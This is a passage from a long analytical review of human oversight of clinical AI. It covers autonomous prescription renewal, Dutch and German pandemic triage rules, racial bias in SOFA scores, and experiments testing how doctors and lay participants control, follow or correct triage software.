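Sánchez proposes that hospitals record how often clinicians override the software and regularly test how well they do without it, but points out that a low override rate may mean either that clinicians accept its advice blindly or that the model is excellent. A hospital could find out which by mixing a few past cases with wrong recommendations into a training session, as the researchers did in their trials, and counting how many of the errors its doctors catch. The result would also help the hospital decide how much to rely on review.

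### When nobody reviews the case

Some medical systems already act without a clinician's approval. The one in use longest detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. The trial that supported its regulatory approval tested it on 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist checking the images at the clinic. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it.

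Prescriptions are a newer and more contested case. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets software from Doctronic renew routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software could renew prescriptions by itself and pass doubtful cases to a doctor. The pilot excluded some riskier drugs, including those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

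Control then has to come from decisions that people made earlier, as it does with a robotaxi. Somebody chose which drugs to include, what the software must ask the patient, and which answers should send her to a doctor. The same "what if" test applies to those choices. If a patient has developed a kidney problem since her last prescription, the software should detect this and stop the renewal. Reviewing 250 cases will reveal common mistakes, but would probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand renewals.

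Responsibility is easier to assign for a system that acts by itself than for one that advises a doctor, because no clinician made the decision and the company cannot plausibly blame one. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail and should carry insurance. Doctronic took out malpractice cover for its software. AMIA wants the strictest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act by themselves.

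Insurance ensures that an injured patient can be paid, but it does not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person at the company, or in the state office that approved the pilot, who understands where the software fails and knows that stopping it is their job. With the retinopathy system, that person can at least start with a measured error rate for the whole arrangement. A hospital that adds a reviewing doctor usually has an error rate for the software but none for the doctor's review, even though the hospital will cite that review if something goes wrong.

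## Pandemic triage: three ways to divide decisions between clinician and machine

A doctor who reviews advice about one patient can take as long as that patient can safely wait. In crisis triage, other patients are waiting too, and a bed she gives to one is unavailable to the rest. She also needs a rule for choosing among patients who would all benefit from it.

### The Dutch plan for code black

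In 2020, the Dutch health inspectorate asked two doctors' organisations to write such a rule. Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG's *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020), the November version, would have applied in every hospital at once after a national declaration of crisis, with no local variations. Together with an earlier plan containing the medical criteria, it set out these steps:

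1. Doctors exclude patients with very poor prospects, using stricter medical criteria than usual.
2. If the remaining patients arrive one after another, the first to arrive gets the bed.
3. If they arrive at about the same time, the bed goes to the patient with a clearly better chance of surviving.
4. If their chances are similar, it goes to whoever will probably need it for less time.
5. Next come health workers who caught COVID-19 after frequent, risky contact with patients, but only if their sector was short of protective equipment.
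6. Next comes the younger generation, in bands of 20 years.
7. If the patients are still equal, the team draws lots.

The order removes the conflict between favouring the young and favouring the fit, because the chance of survival always comes before age. The argument for using age is that everyone should have a similar opportunity to live through each stage of life. The two organisations conceded that preferring a 59-year-old to a 61-year-old feels wrong, but any other boundary would cause the same discomfort. The Dutch cabinet reconsidered its position on the plan after a debate in parliament, calling this an ethical question on which reasonable people could disagree.

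Other considerations could never count, including sex, ethnicity, disability, social position, personal relationships and whether patients had caused their own illness. Patients already in intensive care would not have lost their beds to new patients with higher priority.

A team of at least three doctors, including an intensive care specialist, would have made the comparisons, preferably while free of other clinical duties. Each team would have had a number and a recorded roster, so anyone checking a decision later could find out who made it and why. Families could not have asked for a review because there would have been no time for one. This arrangement comes close to meeting the tracing condition, since every refusal would lead back to particular people who knew the decision was theirs.

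The plan was never used, so the best evidence on how it would have worked comes from a simulation. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, Abma, Olthuis and colleagues (2023) gave eight triage teams from four Dutch hospitals the rules and the files of fictitious patients. Each team ranked eight patients, which took 56 minutes on average.

The rankings were similar but not identical. All four teams that considered a student infected at an illegal party gave her the first or second bed, as expected if blame did not count. They disagreed much more about a 22-year-old woman brought in after her eighth suicide attempt. Two teams gave her the first bed, one put her last among the patients it admitted, and one refused her a bed. Some teams also added their own considerations, partly to avoid choosing by age.

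*Pandemiedraaiboeken in gesimuleerde triagesessies*, by Olthuis, Abma and Oerlemans, describes the same sessions and reports that the intensive care specialist almost entirely determined the forecasts of survival and length of stay. The survival forecast could decide who went first, because the rules required a patient's chance of survival to be more than 20% better than another's. Three teams thought that a pregnant 40-year-old had that advantage over a 54-year-old man with diabetes. The fourth did not, and concluded that it had to draw lots between the two patients.

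A machine would at least apply the same steps in the same way everywhere. It would still need an estimate of each patient's chances, which hospitals elsewhere had already tried to express as a number.

### Scores that treat patients unequally

Many American triage plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It scores each of six measures, such as blood pressure, oxygen levels and kidney function, from 0 to 4. A total of 0 means no sign of organ failure, and 24 is the worst possible result. The plans sorted patients into priority groups by total, with the lowest first.

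The boundaries between groups varied. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) compared three influential systems in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. A patient with a score of 8 would have been in the top group under Maryland's system, but in the second group under Pennsylvania's and New York's.

Miller and colleagues applied the systems to almost 112,000 intensive care stays from before the pandemic. In the top priority group of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. The score had therefore overestimated the risk to Black patients, so some of them would have been placed behind white patients whose chances were no better. One likely cause is creatinine, a substance in the blood that the score uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose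 kidneys work equally well. The gap did not appear in every group.

*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a similar result from 166,751 intensive care patients, in which SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

In the spring of 2020, six Boston-area hospitals scored their patients in case beds or ventilators ran out, though they never did. The scoring system combined SOFA, a measure of organ failure, with a measure of longer-term survival. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) found that 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). With so few patients, the true difference could be much smaller, and the comparison with white patients alone was not statistically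 significant.

A better formula could correct the error that Miller and colleagues found. But Riviello and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score can widen inequality. If discrimination has left some people in worse health, a rule that puts the healthiest first will disadvantage them further. Whether to accept this to save more lives is a moral choice that more accurate predictions do not settle.

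In Boston, reassigned nurses copied the measurements from patients' records, and senior doctors later estimated how long each patient would have lived without the current illness. The Dutch plan also left every decision to doctors, so neither case shows how AI would perform in a real crisis or how doctors would share decisions with it.

### What the law requires

National triage rules differ in the criteria they allow. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared guidelines from six European countries. Most of the guidelines called for the same criteria for patients with and without COVID-19. Israel's national guidance, the *Israeli Position Paper*, allowed only medical grounds and excluded factors such as religion, race and gender. The Dutch rules, which included a preference for younger generations, would have been legally binding during a declared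 crisis.

Germany went furthest in writing triage into a statute, but that statute is no longer in force. In 2021, its Constitutional Court ruled that the legislature had to protect disabled people when intensive care was scarce. The legislature responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, summarised in the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025). Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not use age, disability or frailty as criteria. They could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

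Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations. In a decision published on 4 November 2025, the court declared section 5c void from the start. The federal government had no power to regulate triage in this way, so its law infringed doctors' freedom to practise their profession. The court did not decide whether the rules themselves were acceptable.

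The earlier duty to protect disabled people still stands, and the 16 federal states may now legislate. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. A month after the decision, a member of Berlin's parliament asked the city's government, the Senat von Berlin, what it planned to do, and it replied in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025).

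The requirement for two doctors was a legal form of human control. It would have allowed software to advise the doctors but not to allocate beds by itself. With section 5c gone, federal law no longer contains that protection. A state that wants to restore it will have to consider software as well as doctors, because requiring two doctors to agree does little to ensure human control if both rely on the same software's score.

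### Three team designs

A team design is a fixed way of dividing tasks and authority between a person and a machine. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues described four of them for moral decisions, ranging from a person who makes every such decision to a machine that makes them all. They judged the last one impossible to implement well with the technology of the time. Their 2021 paper reduced the four to three and built a simple version of each for a simulated emergency unit:

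| Design | Who decides | What the machine must know about values | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The doctor, for every patient | Nothing explicit, since it learns from earlier triage decisions | How confident it is, which facts led to its advice, and why it did not advise the doctor's choice |
| Dynamic task allocation | The machine for routine cases and the doctor for moral ones; she can change the division | Enough to recognise a moral decision | Why it kept a patient or passed them on, and which facts shaped its own decisions |
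| Supervised autonomy | The machine, for every patient, using values the doctor gave it beforehand | Enough to make the moral decision itself | Briefly, which facts counted most |

Suppose two patients need intensive care and one bed is free. With **decision support**, the machine recommends one of them and shows each patient's chances of survival, but only the doctor can decide who gets the bed. She may follow poor advice without noticing how much it influenced her. She also still has to make every decision, and reading the explanations adds to her work. If she is too busy to read them, she loses her main way of spotting bad advice.

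With **dynamic task allocation**, the machine detects the dilemma and passes both patients to the doctor while it handles the others. This leaves her more time for the difficult cases, but only if the machine can identify them. If it misses one, it makes a moral decision it was not designed to make, and she will find out only if she checks patients the machine was supposed to handle.

Scarcity makes the division harder to draw, because an admission that looks routine can help create a dilemma later. If the machine admits a patient to one of two free beds and two more patients then arrive, the doctor has to choose which of them gets the last bed, though she had no control over how soon only one was left.

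With **supervised autonomy**, the machine immediately gives the bed to one of the patients. The doctor has already answered questions about her priorities, a process called value elicitation. She watches the results and can correct the machine's values before the next session, but she cannot stop a decision. Nobody deteriorates while waiting for her, which is a benefit in a crisis. However, the decisions depend on how well the machine has captured her values, and it makes them too quickly for her to follow them all.

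Van der Waa and colleagues thought this design could help with responsibility because people can trace each decision back to the elicitation, but only if the questions captured the person's values and the machine applied them faithfully. They also warned about designs that keep a person involved when decisions are made. An explanation may unintentionally push her towards one option, and a supervisor with too much to watch may become an "ethical scapegoat" for decisions she had no real chance to make.

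### A score built from four answers

The simulation shows how much can go wrong between a person's values and a machine's rule. For the second and third designs, van der Waa and colleagues asked each participant four questions, about age, profession, gender and family. For example, participants could prioritise patients over 60, patients under 60, or neither. The machine then scored each patient:

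Score = symptoms + 0.25 × (preferences the patient fits − preferences the patient does not fit)

Severe symptoms count as 3, average symptoms as 2 and mild symptoms as 1. A "no priority" answer adds nothing. A score of 2.5 or more means intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 means an ordinary ward, and anything lower means going home without care.

Suppose a doctor prefers people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with children arrives with average symptoms. She fits all four preferences, so her score is 2 + 1 = 3, and she gets intensive care. A 70-year-old retired plumber without children arrives with severe symptoms. He fits none of them, so his score is 3 − 1 = 2, and he goes to the ward.

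With four preferences, the possible results are:

| Preferences the patient fits | Severe symptoms | Average symptoms | Mild symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, ward | 1.0, home | 0.0, home |
| 1 | 2.5, intensive care | 1.5, ward | 0.5, home |
| 2 | 3.0, intensive care | 2.0, ward | 1.0, home |
| 3 | 3.5, intensive care | 2.5, intensive care | 1.5, ward |
| 4 | 4.0, intensive care | 3.0, intensive care | 2.0, ward |

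The plumber has the same score as a mildly ill patient who fits all four preferences. The formula also has no term for the number of free beds, so as published it would send him to the ward even if the intensive care unit were half empty.

This is arguably human control, because the outcome depends on the doctor's answers. If she had chosen "no priority" four times, the plumber would have scored 3.0 and gone to intensive care, and the nurse would have scored 2.0 and gone to the ward. The rule is also short enough for anyone to check, and an investigator could reconstruct every decision from it.

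But the doctor said only whom she would prioritise, not how much that should count against a patient's symptoms. The designers set that weight by choosing 0.25 and the thresholds. One doctor might prefer parents only when two patients are equally ill, while another might think parenthood matters more than a good deal of illness. Both would tick the same box and get the same machine, so for at least one of them it would not track the reasons behind the answer.

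Her reasons are also not the only ones that matter. The Dutch plan ruled out preferring women or parents, gave health workers priority only under strict conditions, and used age only to choose between patients with similar medical prospects. A machine that perfectly followed this doctor's answers would break the rules her hospital had to follow. The patients, who had no part in the questionnaire, also have a strong reason to want severe illness to count for more than a stranger's preferences.

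Dynamic task allocation might not catch the problem. In the simulation, the machine passed patients to the participant when their scores were equal and only one bed was free. The nurse and the plumber have different scores, so nothing would mark the choice between them as a moral one, even though the doctor's social preferences had decided it. With supervised autonomy, the machine broke ties by taking the first patient.

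So the doctor has some influence over this machine, but not meaningful human control. Van der Waa and colleagues chose simple rules to keep the experiment predictable and did not propose them for hospitals, but a more sophisticated system could hide the same flaw. A designer could reduce it by using only the social preferences the guidelines allow, and only to break ties between medically equal patients. The designer could also show the doctor pairs such as the nurse and the plumber before the machine went into use, and ask whether she accepts the result.

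### What seven health professionals thought

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues tried the designs with seven health professionals. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each spent about two hours in the simulation, first sorting 16 patients alone and then doing a round with each design. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in short questionnaires and discussed their answers in an interview. One participant couldn't try dynamic task allocation because of technical problems.

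The participants found the task fairly realistic, rating it about 76 out of 100. Most preferred decision support because it let them make every decision themselves, although the paper's counts of those who preferred it range from three to all seven. Several were interested in combining decision support's advice and statistics with dynamic task allocation, especially once the technology was more mature.

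Their comments about the advice cast doubt on how much control they had. They took it as confirmation when it matched their own view, and many changed their decision when it didn't. They assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best."

The machine's advice came from ten people without medical expertise. Van der Waa and colleagues had asked them to choose care for each patient, with no limit on the number of beds. The machine recommended their most popular choice, or the next most popular if no such bed was free. The professionals were therefore giving up their own judgement for that of people who knew less than they did and had not faced the shortage.

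This was a flaw in the experiment's materials, but it also tells us something about control. The professionals felt fully in control and highly responsible, and believed that their decisions fitted both their values and the guidelines. Yet they lacked a basic fact about the system that the tracing condition requires somebody in their position to know. None of the three kinds of explanation would necessarily have revealed it, since a list of the facts that led to a recommendation does not show who considered them important. A hospital that introduces such a tool should tell doctors whose decisions the tool learned from before telling them anything about a particular patient.

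The professionals liked the speed of dynamic task allocation, and all valued being able to overrule the machine. But five found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the machine's patients as well as their own, because each bed it filled was one they could no longer use. The other two had seen the machine follow their stated values and let it work on its own. One professional deliberately left patients with the machine so that those patients would receive care sooner. Faster care may well have been good for them, but it also gives professionals a reason to accept the machine's decisions without looking at them.

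All seven participants were uncomfortable with supervised autonomy. Six liked it least, mainly because they could not intervene, and the seventh would accept it only if they could overrule the machine. None felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control, even when they could see the machine following their answers, and none felt responsible for its decisions. One did not feel like a member of a team because they had no part in the decisions.

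Explanations helped little during the task. The professionals read few of them, mostly because they were short of time, and some wanted pictures instead of text. One supervisor pointed out that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Another professional ignored the explanations of the advice because it supposedly came from other doctors. Yet all seven said afterwards that explanations were useful. Designers should therefore be wary of asking doctors in a calm interview which explanations they want, since the answers may not predict what they read when the waiting room is full.

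With only seven participants, the study cannot show how common these reactions would be. All seven also tried the designs in the same order, so some of their discomfort with supervised autonomy may have come from fatigue or from losing a power they had just had. The study recorded how they experienced control but did not measure whether their decisions followed the guidelines and their own values, which was left to later experiments.

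Still, their reaction to supervised autonomy shows a difficulty with tracing. If the machine refuses someone a bed, the obvious person to hold responsible is the one who supplied its values. In this study, that person had answered four questions, had no say in how her answers were weighted, and did not regard the refusal as her decision. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest showing people the consequences of their instructions, for example by simulating the machine's behavior. A doctor who had watched the machine turn away the plumber and then approved the rule would find it much harder to say that the decision was not hers.

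## Measuring control: what the triage experiments found

The 2021 study recorded how much control health professionals felt they had. Van den Bosch and colleagues, from the same group at TNO, also tried to measure control from people's decisions. They mainly wanted to know whether their measures worked, and secondarily to compare the three team designs.

### Three measures of control

The measures draw on a psychological theory that people act to bring about results they intend, and keep adjusting when something gets in the way. Someone who leads a team with a machine has at least three such aims. She wants to direct what the team does, to meet rules that others have set, and to act as she herself thinks right. Each aim has its own measure:

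- **Subjective control** is how far people feel in control. Participants fill in a questionnaire after the task. They also look again at some of the decisions and report whether they are content with them.
- **Normative control** is how far the team's decisions follow the guidelines, as judged by an expert.
- **Moral control** is how far the decisions follow the person's own values. Researchers ask about those values beforehand and compare the answers with the decisions.

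People can feel in control when they are not, as the driving simulator suggested.

A team can also follow the guidelines by luck, so Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a "weak measure" of normative control. They think systematic, sustained compliance is generally good evidence of such control. Sustained compliance is unlikely to be luck, but the machine might follow the rules whatever its supervisor does. A doctor could fall asleep while a well-programmed machine triaged every patient correctly, and the team would still get a perfect score.

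Moral control has the same weakness, and it depends on how well the researchers have captured the person's values. It can also conflict with normative control, as it would for a Dutch doctor who wanted to give parents priority.

Normative control concerns tracking the reasons of whoever wrote the guidelines, and moral control concerns tracking the doctor's own reasons. None of the three measures tests tracing directly, because a person can feel in control without understanding the machine or knowing that she is responsible for what it does.

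### The experiment

In February 2021, 21 people aged 19 to 47 played the role of a hospital physician during code black. All had higher education and none had a medical background. They followed a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines and used their own judgement where the guidelines gave no clear answer.

In each of four rounds, 16 patients arrived at irregular intervals. The participant had three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and could send any number of patients home to be treated by a general practitioner.

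Participants did the first round alone and then answered questions about their values. The other three rounds used decision support, dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, in random order. For dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy, the researchers programmed each participant's machine with that participant's answers.

To measure normative control, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience to judge, for each of the 64 patients, whether intensive care, a ward bed and treatment at home would each comply with the guidelines.

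| Measure | Alone | Decision support | Dynamic task allocation | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that met the guidelines | Fewest | More | Most | About as few as alone |
| Self-rated control | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Moral load | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Average fit with the participant's values (from −1 to 1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

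Overall, 54% of decisions met the guidelines, but there were too few beds to give every patient the care the guidelines called for. The differences between designs are more informative than this overall rate. Participants liked the task least under supervised autonomy. Fewer patients also survived under that design than with decision support or dynamic task allocation, though survival was calculated with a health model that the researchers had invented for the simulation.

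### More control, or only more compliance?

In the abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues write that participants who received advice or shared out the patients "were able to exercise more control". Of the three measures, only the guideline scores support this, and the abstract already lists better compliance as a separate finding. Participants did not rate their control reliably higher with those designs, and they were not reliably more content with the decisions.

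The comparison of self-rated control used answers from only 19 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the designs.

The questions were also poorly suited to measuring control. Participants rated four statements about whether they had trouble keeping an overview, felt time pressure, and made appropriate decisions for most patients, and whether their decisions led to a good distribution of care. None of these statements mentions the machine. Someone who watched the machine make every decision could report no time pressure and a good distribution of care, and so score as if she had been in control. The researchers acknowledge this problem for the statement about distribution.

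That may be why the result differs from the 2021 interviews. The interviewer had asked the professionals about control over the machine, and they complained that they could not intervene under supervised autonomy.

Moral load, the effort and discomfort of making moral choices, has a similar problem. Three of its four statements are about choices participants had to make, such as ones they would be reluctant to make in real life. Under supervised autonomy they made no choices, so a lower score is to be expected. The fourth statement is "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients." A low score can therefore mean that the machine relieved participants of a burden, or that they had stopped feeling responsible. Several participants told the experimenter that they felt less involved when the machine decided. A hospital might welcome the relief, but if people feel detached, it would be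 harder to find anyone who meets the tracing condition.

### What else could explain the guideline scores

Everyone worked alone in the first round, so they had already triaged 16 patients by the time a machine helped them. Some of the improvement with decision support and dynamic task allocation may therefore come from practice. Practice does not explain the differences between the three machine designs, because they came in random order. Having the solo round first also makes the result for supervised autonomy look worse, since the machine did no better than people with no medical training who were trying the task for the first time.

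A bigger problem is that each design was tested on different patients. The researchers made four similar series of 16 patients and used one series for each round, so every participant met the same patients under the same design. If the series for dynamic task allocation included more patients for whom two kinds of care were acceptable, that design would score higher whatever the people and the machine did. Rotating the series between designs would have avoided this.

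It is also unclear who divided the patients in the best-scoring design. According to the abstract, the human assigned some patients to the machine. In van der Waa and colleagues' 2021 paper, the machine instead proposes the division and the person can overrule it. An appendix to the later paper fits the 2021 description better, where the machine passed patients to the participant when their scores were within half a point of each other, and alerted the participant when it could not give a patient the care it had planned.

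This matters because the two arrangements give control to different parties. The good score may be due to participants' judgement if they chose which patients to keep, or to the machine's rule for recognising hard cases if it made that choice. The published scores combine the decisions of both, so we can't tell which of them followed the guidelines more closely.

For supervised autonomy, the low score may say more about one formula than about instructing a machine in advance. The researchers had revised the scoring rule from the 2021 study:

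Score = symptoms + (fitness + age + profession + gender + marital status) ÷ 5

Symptoms count as before, and each other characteristic counts from −1 to 1. A patient needs 3 points for intensive care and 2 for the ward. If no suitable bed is free, the machine moves the patient down a level.

Suppose a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who doesn't work in healthcare arrives, and the participant has expressed no preferences. Following the guidelines, the machine subtracts half a point for the patient's age before dividing by five, so his score is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. He goes to the ward even if all three intensive care beds are empty. Van den Bosch and colleagues give refusing intensive care to a severely ill patient as an example of a possible violation.

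The researchers conclude that control exercised in advance contributes little to meaningful human control. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it tested only one formula, filled in from a handful of answers, and participants never had the chance to correct the machine's values between sessions, which the original design would have allowed.

Finally, the nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants apparently sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep a bed free for someone worse off. This might be excellent triage, but it would count as a violation. Van den Bosch and colleagues noticed the problem but could not determine how often participants did this or whether it worked.

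### Why personal values predicted nothing

The questions about values covered age, profession, gender and family, much as in 2021. The researchers scored each decision 1 if it was consistent with the answers, −1 if it was inconsistent and 0 if it was unrelated. The average scores were close to zero in every round and did not differ reliably between designs.

Van den Bosch and colleagues mostly blame the questions, because a person can tick "yes" without thinking much about what it would mean to turn somebody away. They would now prefer a dialogue, or situations in which people show their priorities by choosing. They also suspect that a photograph and a short text did not make the patients seem real enough to stir moral feelings.

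The scoring also has problems. If a participant favoured married patients, the researchers counted sending a married patient home as inconsistent with her values. But she might have meant that preference only as a tie-breaker, and the patient she sent home might have had mild symptoms. The researchers had also told participants to follow the guidelines first and to use their own values only where the guidelines did not settle the decision, but they scored all 16 decisions, including those in which participants were supposed to set their own values aside.

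Supervised autonomy provides a check on the measure, because the machine's formula included the participant's values. The formula gave them little weight compared with symptoms, but with a good measure the average should still have been slightly positive. It was −0.14. If the measure could not detect values programmed into a machine, it was unlikely to detect them in people's decisions. The result therefore does not show that participants ignored their values, or that the three designs gave participants equal moral control.

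The participants' lack of medical training was only part of the problem. Experienced staff would probably notice more bad decisions and find the task less overwhelming, but the questionnaire and the scoring would still be flawed. To find out whether people control a machine, researchers also need to see how they respond when it gives them a reason to object, and this experiment did not deliberately create such situations.

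### Can people correct a biased adviser?

In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) had participants triage patients in a simulated pandemic with a machine that supplied advice and extra information. Some participants received sound advice, while others received biased advice, which gave them a reason to object. If the human in the loop is an effective safeguard, the two groups' decisions should have been about equally fair.

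The researchers conclude that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to correct the machine's bias, and they describe the study as exploratory. Van der Stigchel's earlier master's thesis on the same question, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), concluded more firmly that participants were not resilient to the bias. The machine in the thesis did not explain its advice, so a design that did might do better.

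Other experiments make the result more believable. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% of the trials where it agreed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its characteristic mistake after the system was removed. If the same happens in triage, a hospital could not undo the harm just by switching off the software.

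*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, however, found that members of the public who used an app or ChatGPT to decide how urgently symptoms needed care often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially those from ChatGPT.

One possible explanation is that a biased recommendation is harder to spot than a wrong one. Advice to stay at home with crushing chest pain is obviously wrong. A biased triage adviser might recommend something defensible for each patient, yet always place one group slightly lower, and someone who sees the patients one by one has little chance of noticing. She might control each individual decision, in the sense that she would reject an absurd recommendation, but have no control over the pattern. Someone who can examine many decisions together, as Miller and colleagues did with the SOFA scores, is therefore better placed to check for bias.

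### Doctors who followed advice they did not trust

Researchers can also measure how much a machine's advice changes a doctor's judgement. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) recruited 32 physicians from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of Vienna's medical university for *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*. Three-quarters of the physicians had made triage decisions before.

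Each physician had four hours to go through the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. For every patient, they did the following:

1. They estimated the patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care.
2. They saw an estimate from an AI system and gave a second one of their own.
3. They decided whether to admit the patient or provide only palliative care, given that resources were limited.

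The physicians saw the same survival estimate, based on an existing score for COVID-19 patients, from what they believed were two AI systems. One appeared to explain its estimates with a graphic of the factors that had mattered most. The graphic mixed real factors with fictional ones, and the researchers had generated its values at random.

They measured influence with a quantity called weight on advice:

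Weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

If a physician first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and changes her estimate to 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The physicians' median shift toward the advice was 0.33. In 30% of cases they did not move, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway. The explanation made no reliable difference (0.31 with it and 0.35 without). The physicians also did not rely on the advice more as the session went on, although the researchers had designed the session to be tiring.

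The typical shift was only four percentage points, but this could matter for patients near the borderline. Physicians admitted about half of the patients they gave a 51% chance of survival. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16, so four points would raise a 50% chance of admission to about 64%.

The physicians reported little trust in the software, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 10. They were fairly good at judging how much it had influenced them, as those who reported more influence had moved further towards its advice. A hospital surveying its doctors may therefore learn more by asking about influence than about trust or control in general, since low trust scores might wrongly suggest that the doctors are keeping a critical distance.

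The study does not establish that the influence was harmful. Weight on advice measures how far physicians moved towards the advice, not whether they should have, and moving halfway towards a good estimate is sensible. The study is also weak evidence about genuine explanations, because this one contained random values and some physicians questioned it. In February 2023, the researchers asked the physicians to look back on the experiment. Those who remembered it gave a median trust rating of 7 to the system that explained its advice and 4 to the one that did not. The explanation had apparently increased trust without changing how much physicians relied on the advice.

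### More control over a less autonomous robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested dynamic task allocation with 72 people and a broader measure of control. They used a simple computer simulation of a burning office building, based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with a firefighting robot. While the robot searched for victims, somebody had to decide, for instance, whether to send firefighters into a dangerous area to rescue a badly injured person.

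The robot first estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas the researchers had built from other people's ratings of similar situations. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous one passed a decision to the human if its sensitivity exceeded 3.5, and the more autonomous one did so only above 5. Participants could take a decision away from the robot or hand one back to it.

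Five scores, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, made up the measure of control:

- how well participants felt able to exercise control, for example without too much time pressure;
- how much they knew about the situation, based on questions during the task;
- how well they understood the robot, also based on questions;
- whether they took over or handed back decisions when they should have;
- how well they understood their own moral responsibility.

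The overall score was the lowest of the five. This fits the idea that control requires all its parts, since someone who understands the robot perfectly but never intervenes when she should is not in control. Participants averaged 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one.

The difference is small and partly results from the scoring method. The less autonomous robot handed participants every decision that people were supposed to make, so a participant who never intervened got full marks for the fourth score. With the more autonomous robot, participants had to intervene whenever a decision scored between 4.2 and 5, because the earlier ratings suggested that people stop being comfortable with a robot deciding at about 4.2. They did so only 27% of the time. The score for intervening properly was the lowest of the five in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot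 and 1% with the other.

Even so, the 27% is important because participants had the authority to take over but seldom used it when the researchers thought they should. The authority to overrule a machine is worth much less if people leave most of its difficult decisions alone.

Only 53% of participants noticed that the robots differed, although one passed 71% of decisions to the human and the other 19%. Understanding the robot was also the part of control in which participants were most often weakest. This is a serious problem for tracing, because people can hardly answer for a division of work that they haven't noticed.

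The researchers also varied how the robot explained its division of the decisions. Some participants saw how much each factor had contributed to the sensitivity score, some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, and the rest saw neither. Those who saw consequences took back more decisions, particularly the more sensitive ones. Seeing the factors' contributions had no such effect, which is consistent with the Vienna result, where the explanation also listed factors. A doctor may learn more from reading that a patient could die on the ward than from a chart of how much age and oxygen levels counted. However, the explanations did not reliably affect the overall control score.

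The participants were mostly young people recruited through the university and personal contacts, not firefighters. The study supports keeping people more involved and showing them what is at stake, but it does not establish how autonomous a robot should be in a real fire.

### What a valid test would need

The most important missing step is the "what if" test for tracking, which CARE-Drive applied to the cyclist scene. For example, a hospital's guidelines might give priority to health workers infected on duty, and the hospital could withdraw that rule halfway through the session. If the person and machine keep favouring nurses, the hospital's reasons do not control the team, however well the team complied before. To test personal values the same way, researchers could ask someone to choose between pairs of patients, program the machine with her choices, and then reverse one of those choices.

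A test should also include planted errors, as the trials of medical advice did, and a consistent bias. Researchers should compare how much of the error and bias people correct with how often they reject good advice, because someone who overruled everything would catch every mistake but still be a poor supervisor.

Tracing requires different questions. Before the machine acts, researchers could ask participants to predict what it will do with a particular patient and to say who will have to answer for the decision. Their predictions would show more clearly than a trust rating whether they understand the machine. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) combines objective and subjective indicators of tracing and asks people for the reasons behind what happened. Those reasons help to separate control from luck. For example, they can help show whether a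 doctor left a patient with the machine because she had checked its plan or because she never saw the patient.

Several experts should judge the decisions, using the same information about free beds that the participants had. They could also work out the best result possible with those beds, so that the 54% could be compared with it. Each group of patients should appear equally often with each design, and the round without a machine should not always come first. The participants should be people who would do the job, and some of them should return after weeks of ordinary use, when they may have grown less alert.

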